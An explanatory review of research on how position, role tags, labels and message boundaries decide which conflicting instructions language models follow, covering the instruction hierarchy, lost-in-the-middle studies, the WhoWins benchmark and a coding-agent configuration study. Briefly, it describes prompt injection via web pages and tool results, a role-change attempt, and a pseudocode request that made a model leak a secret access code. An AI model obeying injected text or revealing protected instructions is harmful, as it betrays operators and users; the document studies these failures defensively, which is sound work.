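# How position, formatting and role tags decide which instructions a language model follows

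## What does a model receive when instructions conflict, and how is obedience measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it. In products built on these models, such as assistants, customer-service bots and coding agents, the input text usually comes from several sources. The operator, the business or developer that deploys the model, supplies a policy. A user types a request. Programs that the model calls, such as a web search or a file reader, return results, and some products add notes that the model saved in an earlier session. Any of this text may contain instructions, and sometimes they conflict, meaning that no single reply can satisfy them all. For example, the operator's policy may require English when the user wants French, or a web page may contain an instruction to forward the user's e-mail. Who wrote an instruction, where it appears, what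 marks surround it and what words introduce it can all affect whether the model follows it, partly because of the form in which the model receives the text.

### From a list of messages to one text

Software that runs a chat model keeps the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content, which is the text itself, and a role, which names the kind of source: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool. For example, a list might contain the system message "Name every field in snake_case." followed by the user message "Emit the response body for the /accounts endpoint. Name every field in camelCase." The user is asking for the data that a web service returns about its accounts. The two messages conflict over how to write the field names, since snake_case gives `account_id` and camelCase gives `accountId`.

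The model does not receive that list. A chat template, a fixed format that belongs to the particular model, first turns it into a single text. With the template's markers put into words, the example becomes:

> (system message begins) Name every field in snake_case. (message ends) (user message begins) Emit the response body for the /accounts endpoint. Name every field in camelCase. (message ends) (assistant message begins)

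A language model receives its input as tokens, numbered units that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the template for the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, lists eight tokens for the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." The format also reserves a small set of special tokens as structural markers. Token 200006 opens a message, a token for the role name follows, and token 200007 closes the message. The special tokens that mark a message as system, developer, user, assistant or tool are its role tag. The context is all the text the model receives, including the markers.

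The last marker in the example opens the reply that the model has yet to write. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for open models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Markers also differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but their templates mark user messages with different tokens, and either model performs far worse with the wrong ones. A role tag therefore affects a model's behavior only because the model was trained on that format. Nothing in the software stops a model from following a user message over a system message.

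A label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." at the start of an instruction, serves a similar purpose in ordinary words. Anyone whose text enters the context can write a label, but the application sets the role.

### The rule that models are meant to follow

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that when instructions conflict, a model should give priority to system messages first, user messages second, its own outputs third and tool outputs last. They wanted to prevent attacks such as prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, like a search result, contains a command that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. They traced the weakness to models that gave an operator's system message and a stranger's web page the same priority, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

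Under the ranking, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car-salesman bot and the user wants answers in Spanish, the model should follow both instructions. If the user says the bot is now a gardening helper, the model should ignore that instruction if it can, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. OpenAI and others have since trained models on such rankings.

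Current versions of the instruction hierarchy have an extra level. The gpt-oss guide puts developer messages between system and user messages, so the full order of priority is system, developer, user, then tool. The role names therefore mean different things on different models. On gpt-oss, the system message holds the model's identity, the date and technical settings, while the operator's policy goes in the developer message. On most other open models, the operator writes the system message.

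OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, also gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Under its rules, order matters only when two instructions of the same rank conflict, in which case the one in the later message replaces the earlier one.

### One conflict in four layouts

If the reply to the example contains `accountId`, the model has followed the user's instruction. It may rank users above operators, or it may ignore role tags and favour whatever comes last. A reply that follows the system message is equally ambiguous, because a model biased towards the start of the text would produce it too. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Position, Role or Label?* that the source of an instruction determines its position, role and label together. The operator's policy comes first,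 carries a system tag and is worded or labelled as a policy, so any of the three could explain why a model follows it.

The WhoWins benchmark keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it is delivered. Suppose the snake_case instruction has the label "Operator policy for this deployment." The conflicting camelCase instruction has the label "Your saved note from an earlier session." and always appears in a user message. The task comes last, in a separate user message. That leaves four ways to send the operator's instruction.

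| Layout | Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Winner under OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| System role, first | snake_case, system message | camelCase, user message | snake_case |
| System role, last | camelCase, user message | snake_case, system message | snake_case |
| Label only, first | snake_case, user message | camelCase, user message | camelCase |
| Label only, last | camelCase, user message | snake_case, user message | snake_case |

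"System role, first" and "label only, first" differ only in the role tag, so a difference in wins between them measures the tag's effect. "Label only, first" and "label only, last" differ only in order.

The two label-only layouts help isolate the label's effect because both instructions have the same role and each appears once in each position. If the model still follows the snake_case line in well over half of the replies from the two layouts combined, position is an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are the label and the model's habits, since it may write snake_case more often anyway. Laddha and colleagues deal with habits by rotating which source carries which option across their scenarios.

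The last column of the table affects which replies count as disobedience. Under the *Model Spec*, a labelled instruction inside a user message has no more than a user's authority, however official the label sounds. So a model that follows the saved note, as one that favours later text would, complies with OpenAI's rule in "label only, first" but breaks it in "system role, first".

Templates limit the method in two ways. The template of Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, rejects a system message that is not first, which leaves three layouts for those models. In tasks with tools, the templates of all the models in the study put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message. Moving the operator's line out of that message also separates it from the descriptions, so the comparison no longer isolates the role tag. The naming task largely avoids this problem because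 it gives the model no tools for doing the job.

### Counting wins

Scoring such a test requires options that exclude each other. "Return JSON" against "return YAML" would fail, because much valid JSON is also valid YAML and one reply could satisfy both. Instructions to use different casings for field names work better. A program checks the field names and assigns one casing to the whole reply, or none if the names mix two styles. Where the choice is between tools or file locations, the program uses the first tool call or the first file written. No second language model has to judge the answer. The competing instructions were also kept close to equal in length, and tasks in which one option was plainly the sensible one were screened out, since a model might pick that option on its merits regardless of its source.

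Many replies follow neither instruction. The model may only ask a question, produce something the program cannot classify, use a style that neither instruction mentioned, or give two answers. Laddha and colleagues count all of these as usable replies. They discard a reply only if it hit the length limit or contained output the software could not parse.

Suppose that, out of 100 usable replies to the naming task, 36 use snake_case, as the operator wants, and 24 use camelCase. Another 22 ask for the account data and write nothing, 12 can't be classified, 4 use some third style and 2 give both versions. The operator's win rate, which counts only the replies that took a side, is 36 of 60, or 60%. Its rate over all usable replies is 36 of 100, or 36%. Whether the operator's policy appears to prevail in most cases therefore depends on which replies are counted.

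Real models show gaps of the same size. With the operator's line sent first, Laddha and colleagues found a win rate of 62.94% for gpt-oss-20b and 41.50% for Qwen3.5-27B with thinking mode off, meaning it wrote no reasoning before its answer. Over all usable replies, the figures were 34.57% and 35.39%. The 21-point lead for gpt-oss disappeared largely because that model so often took no action.

The win rate is usually the better measure for questions about position, tags and labels, because it measures only the choice between the two instructions. An operator deciding whether to rely on a model needs the other figure. Comparing win rates can also mislead, because if a change of layout makes the model act less often, the two rates are calculated from different sets of replies, and this may explain part of the difference between them.

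A third kind of score measures how well the model carried out the higher-ranking instruction. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it on tasks such as extracting the verbs from a text when a lower-ranking instruction is to translate the text into Spanish. A low score might only mean that the model is bad at finding verbs, so every task was also run in two versions without conflict, one with compatible instructions spread over the different roles and one with those instructions merged into a single user message. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) averaged 91.9 on the merged version, 91.0 with the roles separated and 70.0 under conflict. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) averaged 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0. Llama could do the tasks, and most of its drop came from the conflict. The *WhoWins* trials include a similar control, in which each instruction appears without the one it conflicts with.

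The scores also differ in how they treat a model that asks which instruction to follow. *IHEval* penalizes this reply on the grounds that asking treats the two sources as equals, while the win rate excludes it.

### Finding, ranking and carrying out an instruction

However obedience is scored, `accountId` in the reply shows only that the model didn't follow the operator's instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides compliance into three steps, any of which can fail. First, the model has to identify the relevant instructions in the context. Then it has to resolve the conflict by noticing it, attributing each instruction to the right source and applying the ranking. Finally, it has to produce a reply that matches the decision.

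Identifying instructions is hard because the same words can be an instruction in one context and content in another. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, the operator forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the question is something to report, but if the user wants new mail answered, it becomes a request to act on and conflicts with the operator's ban.

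When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can look there for the step that failed. In the naming task, the reasoning might omit the snake_case rule, include both rules but wrongly rank the user's higher, or conclude that snake_case applies before the reply uses camelCase anyway. Kariyappa and Suh observed this last kind of failure in a test where the system message contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the rule that the access code must not appear, but the reply contained it. They treat written reasoning as evidence about the failure and do not assume that it records everything the model computed.

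The distinction is especially useful for position. An early instruction can lose to a later one because the model failed to retrieve it from a long text, or because the model retrieved it but treated the later instruction as a correction. The win rate is the same in both cases, but a reminder near the end of the context might fix the first problem and do little for the second.

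## Are instructions lost in the middle of a long text, as facts are?

Experiments on instructions give little support to the idea that a model is most likely to miss a rule halfway through a long policy, although they do show other effects of position. Most of the evidence that models find text more easily in some positions than in others comes from questions about facts, where the model has to find one passage in a long input and answer from it. Accuracy is often highest when the passage is near the start (primacy) or near the end (recency) and lowest in between, a pattern known as lost in the middle.

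### The curve for facts

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the source of the phrase, tested models of that year on 2,655 questions from real Google searches. Each model received a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search system picked because they were relevant to the question but lacked the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list.

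With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it got 56.1% right from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth. The depth of this U-shaped curve varied between models. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1%, while LongChat-13B dropped from 68.6% when the right passage came first to 55.0% when it came last, with hardly any recovery towards the end.

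A second task needed almost no understanding of language. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, each a key and a value, and had to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models had trouble with pairs in the middle. A longer-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6% right when the pair was in the worst position. When the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. These models process text from left to right, so when the key comes only at the end, they process every pair without access to it. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

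Later studies disagreed about whether the U existed. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that input length explained the disagreement, because studies that found the U had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens and one that did not had used about 100,000. They tested six open-weight models with context windows (the most tokens a model can take in at once) of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured each input as a share of the model's window. They put the needed text first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

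They defined primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. If both are positive, their sum is the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results with 20 passages, for example, give 22.0 points of primacy and 9.4 of recency, or 31.4 in total.

In the six models, the effect was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy at the start fell to or below the level of the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. When the window was full, Llama 3 70B reasoned best about text at the end and worst about text at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, had already shown a similar preference for text near the end, and in long inputs models often did better on the middle than on the start.

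Half the window is not a firm threshold, though. The 20-passage inputs of Liu and colleagues averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which filled over 70% of the standard version's window but under 20% of the longer version's. The two versions still had almost identical curves, with strong primacy in both. Some tasks also produce no U. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports pure primacy in questions about images with retrieved passages, where evidence after the first passage was largely wasted. For questions that need several passages, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* that accuracy was generally lower when distractors separated those passages.

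Veseli and colleagues used pairs of questions to separate finding a piece of text from using it. If the text said that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the first question was whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The second was whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which takes an inference. When a model got the first question right, its accuracy on the second depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. Position mostly affected whether the model found the text. If instructions work the same way, position should matter little for a rule that the model finds easily.

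### Lists of compatible instructions

In all of these tasks, the question specifies what the model should look for. A rule such as "Name every field in snake_case" has to shape the reply even though no question refers to it. Researchers have tested such rules with lists of compatible instructions. Since the model could follow every instruction, a failure can't result from choosing one source over another.

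Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, combined 538 queries with two to ten instructions each, in shuffled order. A typical instruction required a minimum number of words or banned a certain word, and a program checked whether the reply complied. All five open-weight models did worse as the number of instructions grew. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten.

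The models generally followed instructions in the middle of a list at least as well as the first or last ones, and the researchers found no relationship between position and compliance that held across models. The decline therefore probably didn't happen because longer lists have more middle positions. A likely cause is tension between instructions that are possible but hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating one. To measure this tension, the researchers gave the model the instructions two at a time and counted how often it broke at least one of the pair. Longer lists contained more tension, and the model followed fewer instructions in the lists that had the most of it.

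Results may also differ across models because the models have opposite biases. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this with lists of up to 20 requirements for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tested followed early requirements more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored later ones. An older experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), found a similar split. When asked to write a text containing a list of given words, GPT-4 was more likely to include the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones.

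Purpura and colleagues probably overstate primacy because of how they calculate compliance by position. Their figure for the first position covers lists of every length, while the figure for the twentieth covers only lists of 20, and nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15. Suppose a model follows 90% of requirements in lists of up to 15 and 80% in longer lists, regardless of position. With equally many lists of each length, it would score 87.5% at position 1 and 80% at position 20, which looks like primacy. The recency in the other models can't have arisen this way, since the calculation lowers the figures for later positions. But Claude and Gemini peaked at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20, which a general preference for later text would not produce.

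The number of instructions seems to matter as well. In IFScale, a benchmark that Kutomanov also reviews, models had to write a business report following up to 500 instructions, each to include a given word. With few instructions, errors were about as common in the last third of the list as in the first. At 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the late ones noticeably more often, and at the highest counts errors were again spread evenly over the list. A list of ten may be too easy to show an effect of position.

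Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, looked at how the difficulty of an instruction interacts with its position. They wrote 24,000 prompts with seven constraints each and rated a type of constraint as harder if models broke it more often. They then gave every ordering a score:

> score = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier constraint first) ÷ all pairs

Seven constraints make 21 pairs. An ordering that puts the harder constraint first in 14 pairs and second in 7 scores (14 − 7)/21, or about 0.33. A list from hardest to easiest scores 1, and the reverse scores −1.

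Most of the models did better with the hard constraints first. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of constraints when they ran from easiest to hardest and 61.0% when they ran from hardest to easiest. Qwen2.5 7B gained about 5 points from the same change. The gaps were larger when the user added the constraints one turn at a time.

Primacy explains part of this. Constraints on the language of the reply were among the hardest, and Llama 3 8B's compliance with them rose from 28.2% to 67.1% as they moved towards the front. Content constraints, such as adding a postscript, were the easiest and moved towards the back, where compliance fell from 81.2% to 74.6%. Both kinds did better early in the list, and the hard ones had more to gain. But compliance with constraints on letter case, which were also among the easier ones, rose from 49.6% to 59.2% as they moved back, so being near the start can't be the only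 reason the ordering helps. Zeng and colleagues also found no sign of a dip in the middle. When they estimated how much each constraint influenced the reply, constraints in random order had about the same influence at every position.

### One rule in a coding agent's file

In deployed products, a rule that applies to everything the model does often sits among many lines of other text. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such a rule in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code starts each session by reading CLAUDE.md, a file where developers record their project's conventions. McMillan added one instruction to it, presented as a requirement of an internal audit system: every new or modified function (a named block of code) must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each function the agent wrote. In sessions without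 a configuration file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never used the comment, so its appearance in other sessions is a response to the instruction.

McMillan's study covers 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. It varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction, the number of files and whether another instruction contradicted it. The position test used 250 of those sessions, all with Sonnet 4.6 on one web application. McMillan put the instruction on line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 of a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions for each position. Every group had the same five tasks, which ranged from adding a button to building an analytics page. The table compares the results with those for facts.

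| Position | Fact: correct answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 passages (Liu and colleagues) | Rule: functions with the marker, Sonnet 4.6, 250 lines (McMillan) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.8% | 67.7% |
| About a quarter in | 57.2% | 63.2% |
| Middle | 53.8% | 64.0% |
| About three quarters in | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| End | 63.2% | 61.8% |

Accuracy for the fact was 15.7 points lower in the middle than the average of the two ends, while the difference for the rule was less than one point. Tests on the rule found no significant evidence, at the 0.05 level, of a U shape (p = 0.94) or of any difference among the five positions (p = 0.83).

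The experiment would very probably have detected a drop as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. In McMillan's simulations, it had a 99% chance of detecting a shift of 10 points. It could have missed smaller effects. The largest gap was 5.9 points, between the first position and the last, with a margin of error of 5.9 points in either direction. McMillan's conclusion that the design rules out effects of more than about 6 points is too strong for this comparison, because the margin of error allows a gap of almost 12. The top of the file may well have a modest advantage. There is much less reason to think that the middle is a particularly bad place for instructions.

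Moving a rule within a document can have a large effect in other settings. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote code from a specification. When the researchers moved one rule into a row of a matrix without rewording it, average compliance with it rose from 23% to 42%. The whole increase came from one of the two models, which rose from 38% to 78%. The other stayed between 3% and 6% wherever the rule was placed. The move also changed the text around the rule, so its distance from the top may not have caused the increase.

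In McMillan's study, neither the length of the file nor splitting the project's conventions across several files made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file.

The contradicting instruction had no detectable effect either. It prohibited comments inside functions unless they were documentation, and it was in a second file, AGENTS.md, which Claude Code loaded together with the first. The agent wrote the marker in 64.1% of functions with this instruction present and 63.7% without it. The evidence for no effect is stronger here than for position. McMillan's Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 19 to 1. But the marker rule specified an exact piece of text and gave a reason for it, while the other rule was a general point of style, so the agent could treat the marker as an exception.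 Two equally specific rules might interfere with each other more.

### Compliance over the course of a session

The study's largest effect, which McMillan had not planned to test, was that the odds of the agent including the marker were 5.6% lower with each additional function in a session. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the change in percentage points is smaller. If compliance starts at 70%, one additional function lowers it to 68.8%, and ten lower it to about 57%.

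McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and treats it as exploratory until someone replicates it. The decline reappeared in a second codebase and with another model, Opus 4.6, but it varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built the analytics page and by 4.5% when it reorganized a sidebar, but showed no detectable overall trend when it added a login system. The kind of code also changed as sessions went on. In the analytics and sidebar tasks, the agent left the marker out of interface components more and more often but kept including it in pages and layouts. Part of the overall trend may therefore reflect what the agent was writing at each stage.

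The task affected compliance more than anything McMillan changed in the files. Compliance was 71.3% for the analytics page and 45.1% for the sidebar, though both tasks involved about the same number of functions. With the instruction on line 2, Opus 4.6 included the marker in 54.9% of functions and Opus 4.7 in 82.0%, but Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code with a thinking mode switched on. McMillan varied position on its own only with Sonnet 4.6, so the flat result in the table applies to one model and one codebase.

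### Why a rule might behave differently from a fact

In many of the failures in these sessions, the agent seems to have found the rule but not followed it consistently. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still included the marker in 55% of the functions after it. If it had missed the rule, it would have left the marker out of every function. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the instruction, and so had found it, it still left the marker out of 28% of functions. If position mainly affects whether a model finds the relevant text, as it did for Veseli and colleagues, moving such a rule around the file should change little. McMillan leaves open whether the agent failed to pick up the rule at the start of some other sessions.

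Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something later prospective memory, and *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Across three models, compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model had to do another task at the same time. It fell most for rules about the end of the reply. A prompt that emphasized the rule and repeated it at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%, though the experiment didn't test which of these changes helped.

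On this account, a rule's effect depends on how far it is from the point where it applies. Moving a line from the top of McMillan's file to the bottom shifts it by only two or three thousand tokens. The agent's own work probably adds many more over a long session, which would fit both the flat result for position and the decline from function to function. This account would not explain why the login task showed no overall decline.

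McMillan suggests a different reason, which is that a standing rule has no question to point the model back to it. The experiment with random identifiers offers some support, because the effect of position disappeared once the model saw the key before the list. A rule in CLAUDE.md comes before the code the agent writes, whichever line it is on, so the model can take it into account from the beginning. But putting the question first did little for the Wikipedia passages, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

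The file may also have been too short to produce the U, which McMillan says usually appears in texts much longer than two or three thousand tokens. Liu and colleagues did find a drop in shorter texts. With ten passages, their inputs averaged about 1,500 tokens, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.8% when the answer was at the start to 61.2% when it was in the middle. Sonnet 4.6 is a much newer model, however, and may handle a text of that length without difficulty. Also, once the agent had read and written some code, all five positions in the file were probably in the early part of the context, not spread across it.

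McMillan did not ask the agent to repeat the rule from each position, so we cannot compare retrieval with obedience. If Sonnet 4.6 could quote the rule equally well from lines 2, 128 and 250, a fact in the same file would not have been lost either, and the flat result would need no explanation specific to rules.

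## When two instructions conflict, does the first or the last win?

Which instruction wins depends largely on whether both are in the same message. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two conflicting instructions usually won when one message contained both. When each instruction had its own message, the first won much less often in every model they tested. Other evidence suggests that the later instruction wins even within a single prompt, and the position of the task may explain part of the disagreement.

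### The WhoWins experiments

*WhoWins* consists of 1,080 scenarios, each a small task with instructions that no single reply can fully satisfy. There are 240 scenarios for each of four choices: which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output and what order to take three steps in. The other 120 concern whether to carry out an action or decline it. The instructions come from up to five sources: the operator's policy, a code repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a note saved in an earlier session. The policy and configuration appear together in the system message, or in the developer message on gpt-oss.

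Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the 12 Qwen models with thinking mode off and on, while the two gpt-oss models always reason, which makes 26 configurations. They ran most trials three times, and the study produced 1,887,356 scored replies in total. To guard against chance patterns, they looked for some effects in one half of the scenarios and tested them on the other half.

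Most of the instructions are a single line, and all are in English. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote them from a guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. The study includes no closed models, because the companies that host them can add hidden text to the context. Its percentages therefore apply to short, synthetic conflicts in three model families.

### One message or two

The Boundary test, the most direct test of order, used 270 scenarios and only two sources, the user and the saved note. In one scenario, the task was to write values into a configuration file. The user asked for backticks around each value, and the saved note specified double quotes. The researchers sent the two instructions either as separate user messages, with the task in a third, or as consecutive lines at the top of the message containing the task. They sent each version in both orders, so a preference for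 users or for backticks could not give the first instruction an advantage.

The first instruction's win rate was 72.42% to 94.66%, depending on the configuration, when the two instructions shared a message, and 22.95% to 62.65% when they were in separate messages. Within the same scenarios, the rate was 20 to 61 percentage points lower with separate messages. It was lower in all 26 configurations, in both halves of the scenarios. The table includes the highest and lowest figures for each layout.

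| Model | First line's win rate, one message | First line's win rate, separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 72.42% | 30.04% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking off | 84.60% | 62.65% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, thinking on | 94.66% | 57.58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, thinking on | 79.56% | 22.95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.07% | 53.15% |

Splitting the lines into separate messages did not consistently turn primacy into recency. The later message clearly won in 16 configurations and the earlier one in six, all with Qwen 3.5. The other four had no clear winner.

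Merging the lines also put them in the same message as the task, which could have caused the change. A second test makes that less likely, because it put the conflicting operator policy and repository configuration in the system message and the task in a separate user message. Each line came first half the time, and the second line won only 10.80% to 36.21% of the time, so the first line had an advantage even when the task was in a different message. In both tests, though, the task came after the conflicting lines.

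The difference may arise because separate messages imply that time has passed. Someone who sends "use double quotes" after "use backticks" has probably changed their mind, whereas someone who writes both in one message has contradicted themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets the later of two equal-ranking messages prevail. Both messages in the Boundary test had the user role, so the first should have lost every time under that rule, but it won about 53% of the time on OpenAI's own gpt-oss models.

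The note was labeled as coming from an earlier session, so a model could reasonably treat the user's line as newer even when the note came second. Most of the models don't seem to have done so. In a larger set of trials covering all the sources, the user's line and the note won about equally often when the researchers pooled both orders.

When two instructions in the same message conflict, neither is the right one to follow unless something else ranks them. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) likewise treats neither side as correct in a different kind of conflict, where one prompt gives a model two roles or interests to serve with equal authority. Following the first line in the Boundary test is therefore a bias rather than disobedience, but it can still surprise a developer who adds a correction at the bottom of a long prompt.

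*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent prompt with a section that began with an emphatic instruction to read a reference file. In four test cases the agent had no access to files, and it kept trying to open one until it ran out of time. An automated optimizer added a line at the end of the section telling the agent not to call file tools when they were unavailable. This fixed two of the four cases. The other two worked only after a rewrite moved the exception to the top and stated that it overrode any instruction to retrieve files.

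The paper attributes the failure to the agent reading the first instruction and starting the tool call before it reached the exception. This can't be literally true, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything. The agent had the exception available and still followed the first instruction. The case shows that a correction at the end of a prompt can fail, but the rewrite changed both the wording and the position, so we can't tell whether moving the line alone would have been enough.

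### Before or after the task

The Boundary test always put the task last. In the larger set of trials, which Laddha and colleagues call the Ladder, the task appeared at different positions among the other messages, and its position strongly affected the Qwen models.

The relevant trials paired conflicting instructions from two of three sources (the user, the tool result and the saved note) and tested each pair in both orders. On Qwen3-14B with thinking off, the later instruction won 96.10% of the time when it came after the task, whether the task came first or between the two instructions. When the task came last, the later instruction won 74.81% of the time. Putting the task last lowered the later instruction's win rate by 16.80 to 29.29 points across the Qwen 3 models and by 2.52 to 34.56 points on Qwen 3.5. On gpt-oss the difference was 5.63 to 11.17 points, small enough to be chance.

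This also explains why recency looks weaker in the Boundary test than in the Ladder as a whole. With separate messages and the task at the end, the later line won 74.31% of the time on Qwen3-14B with thinking off, almost exactly the same rate as in the Ladder for that arrangement.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. Suppose the task is to produce the response body for a web service. If the next message is "Name every field in camelCase", it looks like a change to the request. The same line sent before the task looks more like a general setting.

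Closeness to the reply could produce the same pattern. A line after the task is often the last thing in the context, while a line before the task has at least one message between it and the reply. The published figures combine trials in which the task came first with trials in which it came between the lines, so they can't separate the two explanations. Putting an irrelevant message at the end in place of the task would be one way to test them. If closeness is the cause, the later line should still lose some of its advantage.

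### Forecasting conflicts among three or five instructions

An agent may face more than two conflicting instructions, such as when the operator, a configuration file and the user each specify a different place to save a file. Laddha and colleagues give an example of why even perfect knowledge of which instruction wins in each pair can fail to predict which one the agent follows when all of them are present.

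Suppose that on each run a model ranks instructions A, B and C in some order and follows the highest-ranked one available. The table shows two models with different ranking patterns.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference orders and how often each occurs | A, B, C: 50%; B, A, C: 20%; C, B, A: 30% | A, B, C: 20%; B, A, C: 50%; C, A, B: 30% |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
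| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| Winner when all three conflict | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |

The two models have identical pairwise results, but A wins the three-way conflict most often in one model and B does in the other. More pairwise trials would not reveal this difference. Predicting the three-way result from pairwise results requires an extra assumption, such as Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are present.

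To find out how well such forecasts work in practice, the researchers fitted simple statistical models to the pairs and used them to predict the three- and five-way conflicts. The first used only the order of the conflicting lines. The second also used whether each line came before or after the task. They scored a forecast by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. They then placed that score between two benchmarks:

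> share of the gap recovered = (forecast's score − score of an even guess) ÷ (score of the reference − score of an even guess)

The even guess gives every instruction the same chance. The reference uses the outcomes observed for each combination of sources in each order and ignores where the task appears. The results for Qwen3-14B with thinking off show the size of the improvement. The middle column gives each score as a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecast assigned to the actual outcomes.

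| Forecast | Score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | −1.606 | 20% | 0% |
| Order of the lines | −1.176 | 31% | 62% |
| Order and position of the task | −1.078 | 34% | 76% |
| Reference | −0.910 | 40% | 100% |

Adding the task's position improved the forecast in all 26 configurations. The score rose by between 0.012 and 0.113, which means the typical probability rose by between 1% and 12% of its previous value. The forecast with the task's position recovered 60% to 76% of the gap on Qwen 3 but only 6% to 32% on gpt-oss, because position affects those models less.

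Individual replies were still hard to predict. Even the reference correctly predicted which instruction would win in only 44.44% to 69.70% of cases, because results varied between scenarios and between runs of the same trial. A developer who tests a conflict once therefore learns little about which instruction will win next time.

### The same lines in realistic documents

Real operators' policies are seldom one line long, so for 50 of the tool and file scenarios, Laddha and colleagues had the writing agents compose text that might surround each instruction. In one scenario, a research assistant at a consultancy has to search the medical literature. The operator's prompt describes the company, its review procedures and its confidentiality rules, with an instruction to use a particular search tool somewhere in the middle. A procedures file, returned as a tool result, names a different tool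 in a similar passage. The agents were not allowed to mention priority, trust or overriding in the surrounding text, or to favour any of the options.

The researchers tested each conflict with the bare lines and with the full documents. On gpt-oss, where the operator's line came first, in the developer message, the full documents lowered its win rate from 75.71% to 45.79% on the 20b model and from 85.03% to 70.05% on the 120b model. Some Qwen 3.5 models showed equally large drops, such as from 47.39% to 15.38% on the 122B model with thinking off. On Qwen 3, where the bare operator line won only 2% to 20% of the time, the documents raised its win rate in half of the configurations.

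The drop on gpt-oss resembles a model overlooking a policy in the middle of a document, although McMillan's test of a coding agent's configuration file found no such drop for a rule that had no competing instruction. The documents changed the position of the line, but they also added length and nearby sentences. The guide for writing them set a length of 180 to 400 words for the operator's prompt, but only 40 to 140 for the user's message and 60 to 180 for the saved notes. The policy therefore usually had more text around it than a competing line in either of the others. A fairer test of the effect of surrounding text would give both sides documents of the same length.

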